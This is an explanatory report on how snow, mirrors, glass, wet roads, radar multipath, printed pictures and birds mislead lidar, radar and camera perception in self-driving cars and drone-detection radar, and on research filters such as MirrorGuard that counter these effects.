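About a third of the points that LIORNet deletes are not snow. Park and Shim accept this because snow makes up a small share of most scans and the filter preserves the main structures, so they rate recall above precision. This is reasonable for walls and road edges but less convincing for cyclists, who return few points even in clear air. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) found that a bicycle about 20 metres from a roadside lidar returned roughly as many points as a car at 40 metres, so losing a few dozen points is likely to matter more for a bicycle than for a car at the same distance. The precision and recall figures count points rather than detected objects, so they don't show how many cyclists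 a filter would erase.

### Higher detection scores in heavier snow

In an October 2026 study, Yang and Bos tested how snow and snow filters affect car detection. Surprisingly, the detectors scored better as the snowfall got heavier.

Yang and Bos introduced WADS-3D, a version of WADS with boxes drawn around the cars. Its 4,100 labelled frames contain 30,104 cars and come from 2,050 full-circle scans, which they rotated to produce separate forward views. They left out pedestrians and other road users because the snowy scenes contained too few. They also used 7,000 frames from the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC), whose lidar has 32 beams instead of 64.

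They tested five detectors of different designs. For WADS-3D, they used detectors trained on KITTI, a clear-weather dataset, without further training. For CADC, they retrained the detectors on half of the data with the snow filtered out, then tested them on the other half with the snow left in.

Yang and Bos ranked the frames by snowfall, using the number of points that DSOR and LIOR together identified as snow. They then divided the frames into groups with similar numbers of cars. On WADS-3D, average precision rose with snowfall for all five detectors. On CADC, it fluctuated more but also tended to rise.

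Next, they filtered the snow out of the test frames and ran the detectors again. Average precision improved by a mean of 6.72 percent on WADS-3D and hardly at all on CADC. On both datasets, the heavy-snow frames still scored higher than the light-snow frames, so the flakes themselves did not cause the difference. On WADS-3D the flakes lowered precision, but something else in the heavy-snow frames more than offset this.

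The best candidate explanation for the improvement in detection is the number of lidar points on each car. In WADS-3D, this number rose with snowfall (a correlation of 0.82), while the distance to the cars showed no clear trend. In CADC, points per car and the strength of the returns both rose with snowfall, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.69. Cars with more points are easier to detect, and nearly all of the improvement came from fewer missed cars. False detections varied, but not enough to cancel the gain.

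Yang and Bos suggest that filtering helped only on WADS-3D because its frames contained more snow. They had up to 19,386 snow points, while the CADC frames had no more than 4,447. Detectors may therefore work without filtering in moderate snow but not in dense snow. This would partly support Vattem and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that neural networks can learn to tell weather from objects, making snow filters unnecessary. But the two tests also differed in their lidars and training. The CADC detectors had trained on winter scenes from the same dataset, while the WADS-3D detectors had trained only on clear weather. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

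### Why snow might add points to a car

One of three explanations Yang and Bos offer is that snow smooths the surroundings by covering bushes and rough verges, which leaves less clutter that could interfere with detection.

Another is that flakes close to a car become part of its outline. A lidar cannot distinguish two surfaces closer together than its measurement error, so a flake just in front of a door may look like part of the door. The extra points from these flakes could raise the detector's confidence in a faint car above its threshold.

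The third explanation concerns the car's paint, which reflects light partly like a mirror when clean. When a lidar beam hits it at a steep angle, much of the light bounces away from the sensor, and some parts of the car return no points. Snow scatters light in all directions, so more of it returns to the sensor and the points are stronger. A thick layer of snow also makes the car slightly larger.

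Yang and Bos take their physical evidence from their own companion study of clean and snow-covered vehicles, which used four types of lidar. They report that snow enlarged the vehicles and strengthened their returns, especially at steep angles and long range. The study was awaiting publication when they cited it.

Even if the companion study holds up, it won't prove that snow on the cars caused the higher scores in WADS-3D and CADC, because Yang and Bos did not compare the same cars on the same streets with and without snow. The heavy-snow frames may contain more cars in plain view, or more parked cars side-on to the lidar. They accounted for distance and size in their statistics, but this can't rule out every such difference. The correlations also rest on few data points, since the published p-values imply ten snowfall groups for WADS-3D and fifteen for CADC. Successive scans largely show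 the same cars, so the 30,104 labelled cars represent far fewer separate vehicles.

The results still cast doubt on earlier estimates. In 2024, Sun and colleagues reported that heavy snow reduced vehicle detection by up to 50 percent, but they had merged four datasets recorded with different lidars. Yang and Bos point out that some of the drop could come from the change of lidar instead of the snow. A 2022 snowfall simulation by Hahner and colleagues showed detection getting steadily worse, but it included only flakes in the air and no snow on the cars.

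Snow still impairs lidar detection. In the study's cleanest comparison, the same WADS-3D frames scored better without the flakes. The total effect, once snow has also settled on the cars, is still unknown. Measuring it would take recordings of the same places in snowy and clear weather. CADC+, a 2025 extension of the Canadian dataset, pairs snowy scenes with clear ones for this purpose. Yang and Bos cite its finding that snow both adds noise to the data and makes scenes unfamiliar to a detector trained in clear weather.

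A white car in front of a white snowbank has little contrast, so it may be harder for a camera to detect even if snow makes it easier for a lidar to detect. *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) reports experts' warnings that snow-covered objects can be hard to detect.

Less is known about how snow affects the detection of people. A heavy coat, a hood and a layer of snow change a pedestrian's outline, and an umbrella or a snowbank can hide half of it. Yang and Bos plan to study whether snow also adds useful points to small targets such as pedestrians and postboxes. It might not, because a small target has less surface for snow to settle on and loses a larger share of its points when flakes block the beam.

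### How Waymo is preparing for winter

Waymo has been testing in snow for years. A company post (Waymo, 2017) described winter conditions in Michigan, from fine powder to slanting sleet, with snowbanks along the streets and ice on the roads. According to the company's all-weather account, its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow by October 2025, mainly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

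The 2025 account also describes how the cars are supposed to handle snow, using cameras, radar and lidar together. Their software distinguishes between snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and it slows the car and adjusts braking when it detects poor grip. Each car shares the weather conditions it detects with the rest of the city's fleet. Engineers make cars slide on ice at closed tracks and simulate rare events, such as snow on Bourbon Street in New Orleans.

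These are company statements, and they include no performance figures, such as how often the software misses a pedestrian in snow or how well it finds a buried lane. They include Waymo's plan to set guidelines for when its cars may operate in local conditions, but don't give the snowfall at which the cars would stop.

Waymo treated the winter of 2025–26 largely as a season for testing. Robert Chen, its product lead for weather, told The Verge it was "a really important season for us", a remark repeated in SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*. In November 2025, the company was starting tests in Minneapolis with a driver behind the wheel, according to MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025). Gizmodo's *Is Waymo Ready for the Icy Streets of Detroit and Denver?* reported that Waymo was also preparing to enter Detroit, again with human drivers at first.

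Driverless operation in snowy cities followed in 2026. As of September 2, Waymo was gradually opening rides to the public in Denver (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In early October, the company began driverless tests in downtown Detroit (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*).

Toronto is at an earlier stage. Waymo plans to carry its first passengers there in 2028, under an Ontario pilot programme (Reynolds, *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto under pilot program for self-driving vehicles*, October 2026). Before then, it has to map the streets and test the cars in local conditions. People will drive the cars at first (Vorano, *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch*, 2026). By early November, residents had seen the cars and were raising safety concerns (MobileSyrup, *Waymo cars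 already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries*, 2026).

Outside commentary on the programme consists mostly of expert opinion rather than measurements of how Waymo's cars perform in snow. Michael Everett, a robotics researcher at Northeastern University, welcomed Waymo's mapping of Boston because of the city's harsh winters. Contreras's *Enhancing Sensory Capabilities of Autonomous Vehicles in Boston* quotes him and notes that self-driving cars still struggle in snow. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that moving to cities with very different weather has large implications for safety. The experts in Hughes's report think more time and training data can solve the problems.

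Waymo's safety record isn't yet enough to judge how safely its cars drive in snow. Zeeshan Qadri, who heads a Canadian industry association for uncrewed vehicles, told Vorano that accidents had fallen wherever Waymo launched. But Waymo built most of that record in warm cities, so using it to predict safety in a Toronto January assumes that the cars handle snow about as well as sunshine.

It may soon be possible to compare different sets of sensors in Detroit. Tesla has begun testing robotaxis there that rely on cameras alone, which makes them cheaper than Waymo's cars, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). A fair comparison would have to count both crashes and the hours each company keeps its cars off the road, because a fleet that parks whenever it snows could have an excellent safety record but provide little evidence that its sensors work in snow.

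## Mirrors, glass and wet surfaces

A lidar can only detect a surface that sends some of the laser light back the way it came. Most surfaces do, because they are rough on the scale of the laser's wavelength, about a thousandth of a millimetre, and scatter light in all directions. Mirrors, windows, polished metal and still water are smooth at that scale, so they reflect the beam in a single direction, at the same angle to the surface as it arrived. This is called specular reflection. Unless the beam hits such a surface squarely, very little light returns directly to the sensor.

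### Gaps and ghost objects

What the lidar records depends on where the mirror reflects the beam. If the beam goes into the sky, nothing comes back, and the point cloud has a gap where the mirror is. Open air leaves the same kind of gap, so software can't detect a glass wall from the gap alone.

If the reflected beam hits a second object, some light can return by way of the mirror. The lidar's software assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it records a point along the original beam at a distance of

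d = (sensor to mirror) + (mirror to object)

as Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, set out. Suppose a mirror is 10 metres from the lidar and the reflected beam hits a post 6 metres from the mirror. The pulse travels 16 metres to the post and 16 metres back, which takes about 107 nanoseconds. The lidar therefore records a point 16 metres away along the original beam, 6 metres behind the mirror. There is no post at that spot, only a ghost object.

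Every beam that reaches the post through a flat mirror follows the same rule, so the ghost has the post's size and shape, reversed left to right. The ghost is harder to remove than snow because snow filters delete points with few close neighbours. A ghost's points lie close together on what looks like a solid surface and can persist from scan to scan.

A car's own reflection can also appear as a ghost. If the car drives straight towards a mirrored wall at 30 km/h, its reflection appears to approach from behind the wall at 30 km/h, and a tracker could register it as an oncoming vehicle.

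Ghosts are usually dim because the light reflects off the surface twice. If the surface reflects a share ρ of the light each time, the ghost's echo has ρ² of the strength it would have if no light were lost in the reflections. A mirror that reflects 90 percent of the light leaves 81 percent of the echo, while an ordinary window that reflects about 8 percent leaves about 0.6 percent.

### Reflecting surfaces on ordinary streets

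The windows of many modern buildings reflect much more laser light than that. Shao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GRAR*, explain that the energy-saving coating on low-emissivity glass lets visible light through but strongly reflects the near-infrared light that lidars use. A façade that looks transparent to a driver can therefore act as a mirror for the car's lidar. Some of the laser light may still pass through the glass and return from the rooms inside, so the points that appear behind the façade can be a mix of real ones from the building and ghosts from the street.

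More sensitive detectors increase a lidar's range but also pick up more of the weak echoes that produce ghosts, according to *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested a pedestrian detector at glass-walled walkways, building entrances and similar places. It labelled 75.8 percent of the ghosts as pedestrians when the lidar kept the two strongest echoes from each pulse, and 67.9 percent when the lidar kept three. The test covered only 102 frames from sites chosen for their glass, so it doesn't show how often a car would meet such ghosts in normal driving.

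Ghosts can also cause errors in a vehicle's estimate of its own position, because software that matches successive scans treats the ghosts as fixed landmarks. On short routes near glass, the average position error was 0.7 metres with two echoes and 1.5 metres with three. Ikeda and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can put a car on a lane boundary on an ordinary road.

Wet roads mainly cause gaps in lidar data. MIT Media Lab's *Detecting and Mapping Transparent or Mirror-like Surfaces with Lidar* lists wet and icy patches among the hazards that lidar can miss. A beam from a lidar 2 metres above the road meets the surface 20 metres ahead at an angle of less than 6 degrees, so a film of water reflects most of the light forward, away from the car. If that light hits the vehicle in front, the lidar can record an upside-down ghost of that vehicle below the road. Software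 can use the road's height to discard the ghost, but it can't recover the missing points from the road surface.

The polished side of a tanker lorry should produce both gaps and ghosts, although its curve would distort the ghosts. The convex mirrors that help drivers see around blind corners could do the same.

The vehicle's own bodywork is another reflector, always within a few metres of the sensors. In 2020, Waymo applied for a patent on a way to filter out these reflections. In the application, *Self-Reflection Filtering*, Chen, Hu and Chaussee (2022) warn that the reflections can create phantom objects or make a real object appear in the wrong place.

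Waymo's proposed filter uses a 3D model of the vehicle. For each lidar point, the software draws a straight line from the sensor to the point. If the line passes through the bodywork, the light can't have taken that route, so the software discards or flags the point. An articulated lorry's trailer swings from side to side, so the software must first estimate the trailer's angle and adjust the model.

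The application shows that Waymo, a leading developer, considered self-reflections a problem worth solving, but not how often they occur or whether the company's cars use this filter.

### Radar ghosts

More surfaces act as mirrors for radar than for lidar, because a car radar's wavelength is several thousand times longer. A guardrail or concrete wall that scatters laser light can be smooth enough to reflect radio waves in a single direction.

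Suppose a car is 40 metres straight ahead of the radar and a guardrail runs parallel to the road, 4 metres to the radar's right. Some of the signal travels directly to the car but bounces off the guardrail on the way back, making the return path about 40.8 metres. The radar halves the total distance and reports an object 40.4 metres away in the direction the signal came from. This puts the ghost nearly 4 metres beyond the guardrail.

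A radar ghost can be identified because its signal leaves in one direction and returns from another. A radar with several transmitting and receiving antennas can estimate both directions. *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (Kweon and Monga, 2026) improved these estimates by adding the geometric rule that a ghost should share either its outgoing or its returning direction with a real object. Compared with an earlier method, this reduced the error by 87 percent with one real object and 72 percent with three.

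Those results come entirely from simulation. The check also can't catch a signal that reflects off the guardrail both on the way out and on the way back, because it leaves and arrives in the same direction. Kweon and Monga leave these signals out of their model, partly because a longer path weakens them.

Tunnels produce many radar ghosts because the walls and roof surround the traffic. The simplest remedy is to delete every point outside the road, but this discards useful information. In *Ghost Points Matter*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) used the ghosts to find the vehicles that caused them. Their radar, mounted in the tunnel, doesn't measure height, so each ghost could have come from several places on the road. The software calculates these possible positions from a model of the tunnel, then chooses between them using signal loss and distance from the vehicles in the previous frame.

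In a public tunnel, the system achieved an F1 score of 91.5 percent, a measure that combines precision and recall. In controlled tests, it scored above 91 percent even when a lorry completely blocked the direct path between the radar and a car, because signals reflected off the tunnel could still reach the car. This would be harder to do from a moving vehicle. The tunnel radar stays in one place and has an accurate model of its surroundings, while a car would need such a model for every tunnel and would have to know its position within it.

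### Pictures that cameras mistake for people

Image-recognition software can mistake a picture of a person for a real person, since both can produce nearly the same pattern of pixels in a camera image. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* describes an example from Cognata, a company that makes driving simulators. A van had a photograph of cyclists on its back doors, and the software identified them as real.

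Such a picture can also mislead software about distance. A cyclist printed at half life size on a van 10 metres ahead fills as much of the image as a real cyclist 20 metres ahead. A lidar would show a flat panel where the camera software reports a cyclist.

Reflections in shop windows pose a similar problem for cameras, made harder because the reflected people move. Reflected light can also confuse military sensors. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

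### Mirrors and a complete driving system

A ghost in the point cloud would do little harm if the rest of the driving software rejected it. Yahia and colleagues tested whether it would by using mirrors to create ghosts and hide objects from a self-driving Kia Soul on a closed site. The car had a roof-mounted lidar and ran Autoware, an open-source driving system.

The software treated the ghosts as real obstacles. It labelled ghosts with few points "unknown" and labelled denser ones "car" with confidence scores of 65 and 74 percent. When the car drove itself at 8 km/h, it stopped for the ghosts. It stopped before a turn, partway through it, or abruptly with the ghost only a few metres away, depending on when the ghost came into view.

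Mirrors also made a real traffic cone disappear from the point cloud in every configuration tested, and Autoware marked the cone's position as free space. In the tests with the full driving system, the mirrors redirected the lidar's beams to the ground. The resulting points looked like ordinary road, so software that searches for gaps in the data would not have detected a problem.

Yahia and colleagues did not report letting the car drive itself towards the hidden cone. The experiment therefore shows that a mirror can make perception software miss an obstacle, but not that the car would have hit it. The only crash was in a simulation, where the car made an emergency stop for an obstacle that wasn't there and the vehicle behind ran into the car.

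The real tests took place at low speed in dry weather, and the object detector used only lidar. A robotaxi with cameras and radar might reject the same ghost. But Yahia and colleagues point out that a camera can miss a real object in the dark, so a car can't safely ignore everything that only its lidar detects.

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, suggests that the label matters less than those confidence scores imply. The researchers ran the same type of detector on 216 scans from the experiments, each containing a ghost, and it labelled the ghost as a car in only 13. However, Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in the car's path, whatever the label. In the three recordings with the strongest reflections, software that only groups nearby points placed an obstacle in or very near that path in 41 of 85 scans.

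Neither paper cites a public report of a crash attributed to a reflection. This is only weak evidence that reflections are harmless, because a ghost leaves no trace at the scene and investigators would probably need the raw sensor data to recognise one. The evidence that reflections are dangerous on public roads therefore comes from physics and experiments, and there is no reliable estimate of how many crashes they cause.

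### Finding the mirror

One way to identify a ghost is to find the mirror that produced it. A multi-echo lidar may pick up a faint echo from the mirror itself as well as the stronger one from the reflected object. Kim and Paek, in *LiDAR Reflection Recovery via Shadow Boxing*, used these faint echoes to locate a mirror in an indoor laboratory:

1. The software looks for a dense cluster of second echoes and checks whether they lie on a flat surface.
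2. It draws a box behind that surface and treats the points inside as reflections.
3. It flips those points back across the mirror to their true positions.

The corrected points showed the far side of objects, which the lidar could not detect directly. But second echoes made up just 0.4 percent of all points, and their number varied greatly with the mirror's angle. The software was also too slow to keep up with the lidar's ten scans a second, handling 8.8 with a graphics processor and 2.7 without one.

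A more basic weakness, according to Waymo's patent application, is that a surface may be so mirror-like that it returns no echo of its own. The ghost then becomes the first echo and looks like an ordinary object. Windows create the opposite problem, because the box behind the glass may contain real people inside a shop.

### Comparing scans and waveforms

Another approach compares lidar scans from several positions. The reflection of a stationary object in a flat mirror stays in one place, but the lidar detects it only when its beams reflect off the mirror. From other positions, the lidar may find empty space at the same spot. Shao and colleagues note that this method works in controlled indoor scenes but requires several accurately aligned scans. A passing car can scan each mirror only briefly, and other traffic moves between scans.

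Shao and colleagues instead use photographs and lidar data to find the glass, then check whether each point behind it has a matching point at the mirrored position in front. Their method outperformed earlier ones on several public datasets. However, it works on detailed scans from stationary surveying equipment, and a car's lidar usually records far fewer points on each object.

Full-waveform lidar provides more information from a single position. Ikeda and colleagues trained a neural network to classify each peak in the returning light as an object, glass, a ghost or noise. The network removed 91.8 percent of ghost points. In the pedestrian test, the share of ghosts that the detector labelled as people fell to 1.34 percent. On the short routes near glass, the average position error fell to about 0.25 metres.

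This is the largest reduction in false pedestrians in any of these studies, but it depends on data that most car lidars discard. The training data come mainly from glass in clear weather, so the results may not apply to wet roads or polished metal.

### The MirrorGuard filter

Bouferroum and colleagues designed MirrorGuard, published in November 2026, to work with an ordinary lidar that reports one echo per pulse. MirrorGuard relies on three physical facts: the straight line from the lidar to a ghost must pass through the mirror, an opaque mirror blocks any direct view of what is behind it, and the double reflection makes the ghost dim.

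The software first looks for flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors, then for groups of points that appear to lie behind them. It usually waits for at least four scans before confirming that a group is a ghost. It then deletes the ghost's points before the object detector receives the scan.

On nine recordings from the 2025 experiments, MirrorGuard removed 96.31 percent of the ghost points, and 98.30 percent of the points it removed were reflections. It wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points. The table shows how this affected driving decisions.

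| Test | Without MirrorGuard | With MirrorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scans with a ghost in or near the car's path | 41 of 85 | 1 of 85 |
| Simulated drives in which the car stopped for a ghost | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Simulated drives in which a following car hit it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Older defences against false lidar signals did badly on the same recordings. Two missed all 191 ghosts in the test because they are designed to detect physically inconsistent signals, and a reflected pulse is a genuine echo that took an indirect route. Neural networks trained on the recordings did better, and one removed 98 percent of the ghost points. But that network's average fell to 50 percent when its training data left out the mirror angle used in the test, another case of distribution shift. MirrorGuard, which has no trained model, removed about 97 percent of the ghost points in the same comparison.

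While it waits for confirmation, MirrorGuard holds back points from directions where it detects a possible mirror, about 5 percent of a scan on average. In the simulated drives, these points reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 6 metres in 0.73 seconds, so the delay could matter if some of the held-back points come from a real pedestrian.

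The filter also missed the ghost in two simulated drives at 35 km/h, because the ghost appeared in only three scans. When the researchers roughly doubled the ghosts' brightness, the share of ghost points removed fell to 89 percent on the real recordings and 82 percent in simulation. MirrorGuard is not designed to recover objects hidden by a mirror or to handle curved mirrors.

MirrorGuard's performance on ordinary streets is largely unknown. All nine recordings came from one site, with one lidar and mirrors placed there for the purpose. The filter also assumes that nothing behind a reflecting surface is directly visible, which can be false for a window. In two public recordings of city driving, one of which passed a row of shopfronts, MirrorGuard deleted no real objects from the car's path, but this doesn't show that it can remove ghosts produced by glass. Bouferroum and colleagues leave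 dedicated tests on glass façades and wet roads to future work, although a car is far more likely to encounter these than a freestanding mirror.

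## Birds on the road and on air-defence radar

In January 2017, nuTonomy, a start-up from Cambridge, Massachusetts, was testing a self-driving car in laps around a site in Boston, with an engineer at the wheel ready to take over, according to GBH's *Self Driving Car Hits the Road in Boston* (2017). The car had covered about 100 miles when gulls became a problem. It could usually ignore one gull because it was so small, but a flock "looks like a big object", the company's chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, told the Boston Globe, as reported in Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars*.

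NuTonomy had already tested its cars in Singapore, where they met no such flocks of gulls. The Drive's *NuTonomy's Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks* describes how the car in Boston slowed for anything it didn't recognise and crept towards the gulls until they flew away. Engineers then trained the software on images of gulls, as they did for recumbent bicycles and Boston's buses. Iagnemma wanted the car to recognise birds so that it could predict that they would take off.

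### Grouping points and ignoring small objects

Iagnemma did not explain which part of the software merged the gulls, but a common way of finding objects in a point cloud would do it. After removing the road surface, the software works as follows:

1. It picks any remaining point and starts a group.
2. It adds every point within a set linking distance, such as half a metre.
3. It repeats the search from each new point until it finds no more within reach.
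4. It draws a box around the group and starts again with the points left over.

A gull 30 metres away might return two dozen points to a high-resolution lidar, enough for the software to draw a box about half a metre long around it. If a dozen gulls stand with 40-centimetre gaps between them, their points are close enough for the software to group the whole flock as one object, which can be as large as a car.

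A shorter linking distance would separate the gulls but could break up real vehicles. At 100 metres, the beams of a lidar with 0.2-degree horizontal spacing are 35 centimetres apart. With a linking distance of 30 centimetres, the back of a car at that range would split into vertical slices one point wide. Engineers can increase the linking distance with range, as the snow filters do, but then distant gulls merge again.

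Minimum-size rules add another risk. An autonomous car that braked for every leaf, plastic bag and sparrow would be unusable, so designers may set the software to ignore groups of points below a certain size or number. In the example above, each slice of the car has only eight or nine points, so a ten-point minimum would discard every slice and the software would miss the car.

Size is also a poor guide to whether a car can safely ignore an object. A brick is smaller than a gull, and the lidar may detect only the head and one shoulder of a child crouching between parked cars. Teaching the software to recognise birds reduces the need for a size rule, but makes it more dangerous to mistake something else for a bird. NuTonomy's car slowed for unknown objects, but if it labelled a small dog as a gull, it might predict that the dog would fly off and not slow down.

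### How later systems treat animals

NuTonomy later released nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. It uses a single label, "animal", for everything from rats and birds to deer, and fewer than one in a thousand of its labelled boxes are animals. The standard nuScenes object-detection test excludes animals, so recognising gulls does not improve a detector's ranking.

Carmakers have paid more attention to animals heavy enough to injure the people in the car than to birds. Volvo developed a detection system for large animals such as elk and deer, but it misjudged the distance to kangaroos during tests in Australia. The system relied partly on the ground as a reference point, so a kangaroo in mid-hop appeared farther away than it was.

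Public evidence on collisions with small animals is still incomplete. Waymo's safety comparisons mainly count crashes that injure people or set off airbags, so they leave out cases such as the cat killed by one of its cars in San Francisco in October 2025. It is also impossible to tell from such a death alone whether the software failed to detect the animal, discarded it as too small or detected it too late.

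### Why small drones look like birds on radar

Radars that detect aircraft have long used a similar rule, often suppressing echoes from small, slow, low-flying objects. Small drones fit that description, as *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) points out. To find drones, a radar has to keep those echoes, and many of them come from birds.

The strength of a radar echo doesn't distinguish a bird from a drone. Engineers express it as a radar cross-section, the area that an ideal reflector would need to return an equally strong echo. The 2022 paper gives a cross-section of 0.02 square metres for one medium-sized consumer drone and notes that birds have similar values. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) cites experiments with the same result.

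Drones and birds can also overlap in speed and height. *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes drones that fly slower than 10 metres a second and between 30 and 150 metres above the ground, where there may also be many birds. A conventional airport radar can hardly detect a drone at such speeds.

### Wingbeats and rotors

A better clue comes from the moving parts. When an object approaches a radar, its echo returns at a slightly higher frequency than the radar transmitted. This Doppler shift is

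f = 2v/λ

where v is the speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. At 24 gigahertz, the wavelength is 1.25 centimetres, so an object approaching at 10 metres a second shifts the frequency by 1,600 hertz, whether it is a drone or a gull.

A drone's propellers add much larger shifts. Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, give the example of a popular quadcopter whose 13-centimetre blades turn about 100 times a second, so the tips move at 2π × 0.13 × 100 ≈ 82 metres a second. A tip swinging towards the radar adds up to 13,000 hertz to the shift from the drone's body, and a tip swinging away subtracts up to the same amount. On a plot of frequency against time, the drone appears as one strong line with a wide spread of fainter echoes on both sides.

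Wings move far more slowly than rotors. Rahman and Robertson pointed two radars from a laboratory window in St Andrews, Scotland, at three drones and four trained birds of prey, the largest of them a tawny eagle. The birds beat their wings four to six times a second. Each beat produced a brief flash near the line produced by the bird's body, instead of the wide spread from a rotor. Both radars showed the difference clearly, but no target was more than about 170 metres away.

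Even at that distance, the radar did not always record the telltale wingbeats, because the birds flapped mainly on take-off and landing and glided in between. A wild gull that happened to cross the beam also glided through.

The rotor blades that helped identify the drones returned 20 to 40 decibels less energy than the body, or 100 to 10,000 times less. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the signal spreads out on its way to the object and the echo spreads out again on its way back. If the blades return 100 times less energy than the body, the radar therefore loses them at about a third of the distance, since the fourth root of 100 is 3.2. A radar that can just detect a drone's body at 6 kilometres would detect such blades only within about 1.9 kilometres, or about 1.1 kilometres if they were 1,000 times weaker than the body.

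Ahmad and colleagues list other ways to lose the signal. Plastic or carbon blades reflect little, and guards around the blades can hide them. In towns, the rotating parts of roof fans, generators and air-conditioning units can produce a pattern like a drone's, so the radar may mistake them for drones. The radar must also observe the target for long enough to record the pattern, which is difficult for a cheap long-range radar that sweeps and points in each direction only briefly.

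Without the rotor signal, a distant drone can look much like a gliding gull on radar, because each appears as one line of similar strength and speed. Software then has to classify the object by how it flies, which is a weak clue because both drones and birds fly straight, climb and circle.

### Recent bird-and-drone tests

Several recent tests come from the University of Birmingham, whose radars overlook the city and cover a whole sector continuously instead of sweeping across it. For his doctoral thesis, *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance*, White (2024) recorded 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks at distances of up to 5 kilometres. A neural network classified drones with more than 98 percent accuracy when they had a rotor signal and about 90 percent when they did not.

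The University of Birmingham's *Drone surveillance* reports that a similar network was 92.5 percent accurate overall and labelled 5.4 percent of bird samples as drones. The smaller or more distant a drone was, the more likely the network was to misclassify it as a bird.

The hardest of the Birmingham tests used two small consumer drones, weighing 249 and 895 grams, that showed no rotor signal. In *Bird and micro-drone spectral width and classification*, White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023) gave a neural network about 5.5 seconds of radar data at a time.

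A Chinese team tested whether they could distinguish birds from drones by flight path alone, using a military anti-drone radar. The radar can detect a target with a cross-section of 0.01 square metres at 2 kilometres or more. In *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the first few positions in each track, together with values such as speed, height and signal strength. A camera system confirmed whether each target was a bird or a drone. The radar takes two seconds per sweep, so collecting five positions takes 10 seconds.

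| Test | Sample | Drones caught | Birds flagged as drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues, no rotor signal | 27 drone flights, 35 bird flights | 91% | 14% |
| Tong and colleagues, 10 seconds | 40 drones, 571 birds | 80% | 3.2% |
| Tong and colleagues, 20 seconds | 37 drones | 84% | 3.6% |
| Tong and colleagues, simpler method, 10 seconds | 40 drones, 571 birds | 50% | 0.4% |

The simpler method, a random forest, wrongly flagged only two birds but missed half the drones. Choosing a confidence threshold involves the same trade-off.

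Tong and colleagues present the extra 10 seconds of tracking as a gain in accuracy, but the percentages correspond to 32 of 40 drones and 31 of 37. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. With 30 seconds of tracking, the network caught fewer drones and flagged more birds, perhaps because fewer tracks were long enough for training.

The Birmingham results may be optimistic for a different reason. Nobody had tagged the wild birds, so White and colleagues inspected the radar plots and kept those that were unambiguously birds. This removed the confusing cases that an operator would most want the software to handle. In addition, nearly all the drones flew within 2 kilometres of the radar, while the birds were spread across its field of view, so the network may have learned partly to separate near targets from far ones.

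White and colleagues also tested a simple measurement, the width of the line that a target's body leaves on the plot. A single bird usually leaves a wider, less steady line than a single drone, and this difference alone distinguished them with about 82 percent accuracy. Flocks made the task harder. When several targets shared the same patch of sky, the software measured their combined echo, and accuracy dropped by up to 18 percentage points.

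### One drone among a thousand birds

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if drones are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of drones and wrongly flags 2 percent of birds. On a night with one drone and 1,000 birds, it will raise about 20 false alarms and probably one real one. The share of alarms that are real is

(drones × share caught) / (drones × share caught + birds × share wrongly flagged)

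which gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 20) ≈ 4.5 percent, or fewer than one in 20. The classifier has an accuracy of about 98 percent, yet an operator who dismissed every alarm as a bird would be right more than 95 percent of the time.

The table applies the same formula to Tong and colleagues' main test, then to their network's error rates on the invented night.

| Case | Drones | Birds | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
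|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 20 | 4.5% |
| Tong and colleagues' test | 40 | 571 | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| Same network, invented night | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 31.5 | 2.5% |

The last two rows use the same network with the same error rates and differ only in the mix of birds and drones. In the test, one target in 15 was a drone, a far higher share than most airports or bases would expect on an ordinary night.

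Real radars may have to handle more targets than the invented one. Ahmad and colleagues counted the tracks from a drone-detection radar made by the defence company Thales at six sites in Britain and France. Within a quarter-circle reaching out to 7.5 kilometres, the radar recorded between about 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour on average. Some of these were probably cars or people, and simple rules on height and speed would remove many of them. But at 9,000 tracks an hour, a classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. To keep false alarms to one an hour, it could wrongly flag only one track in 9,000.

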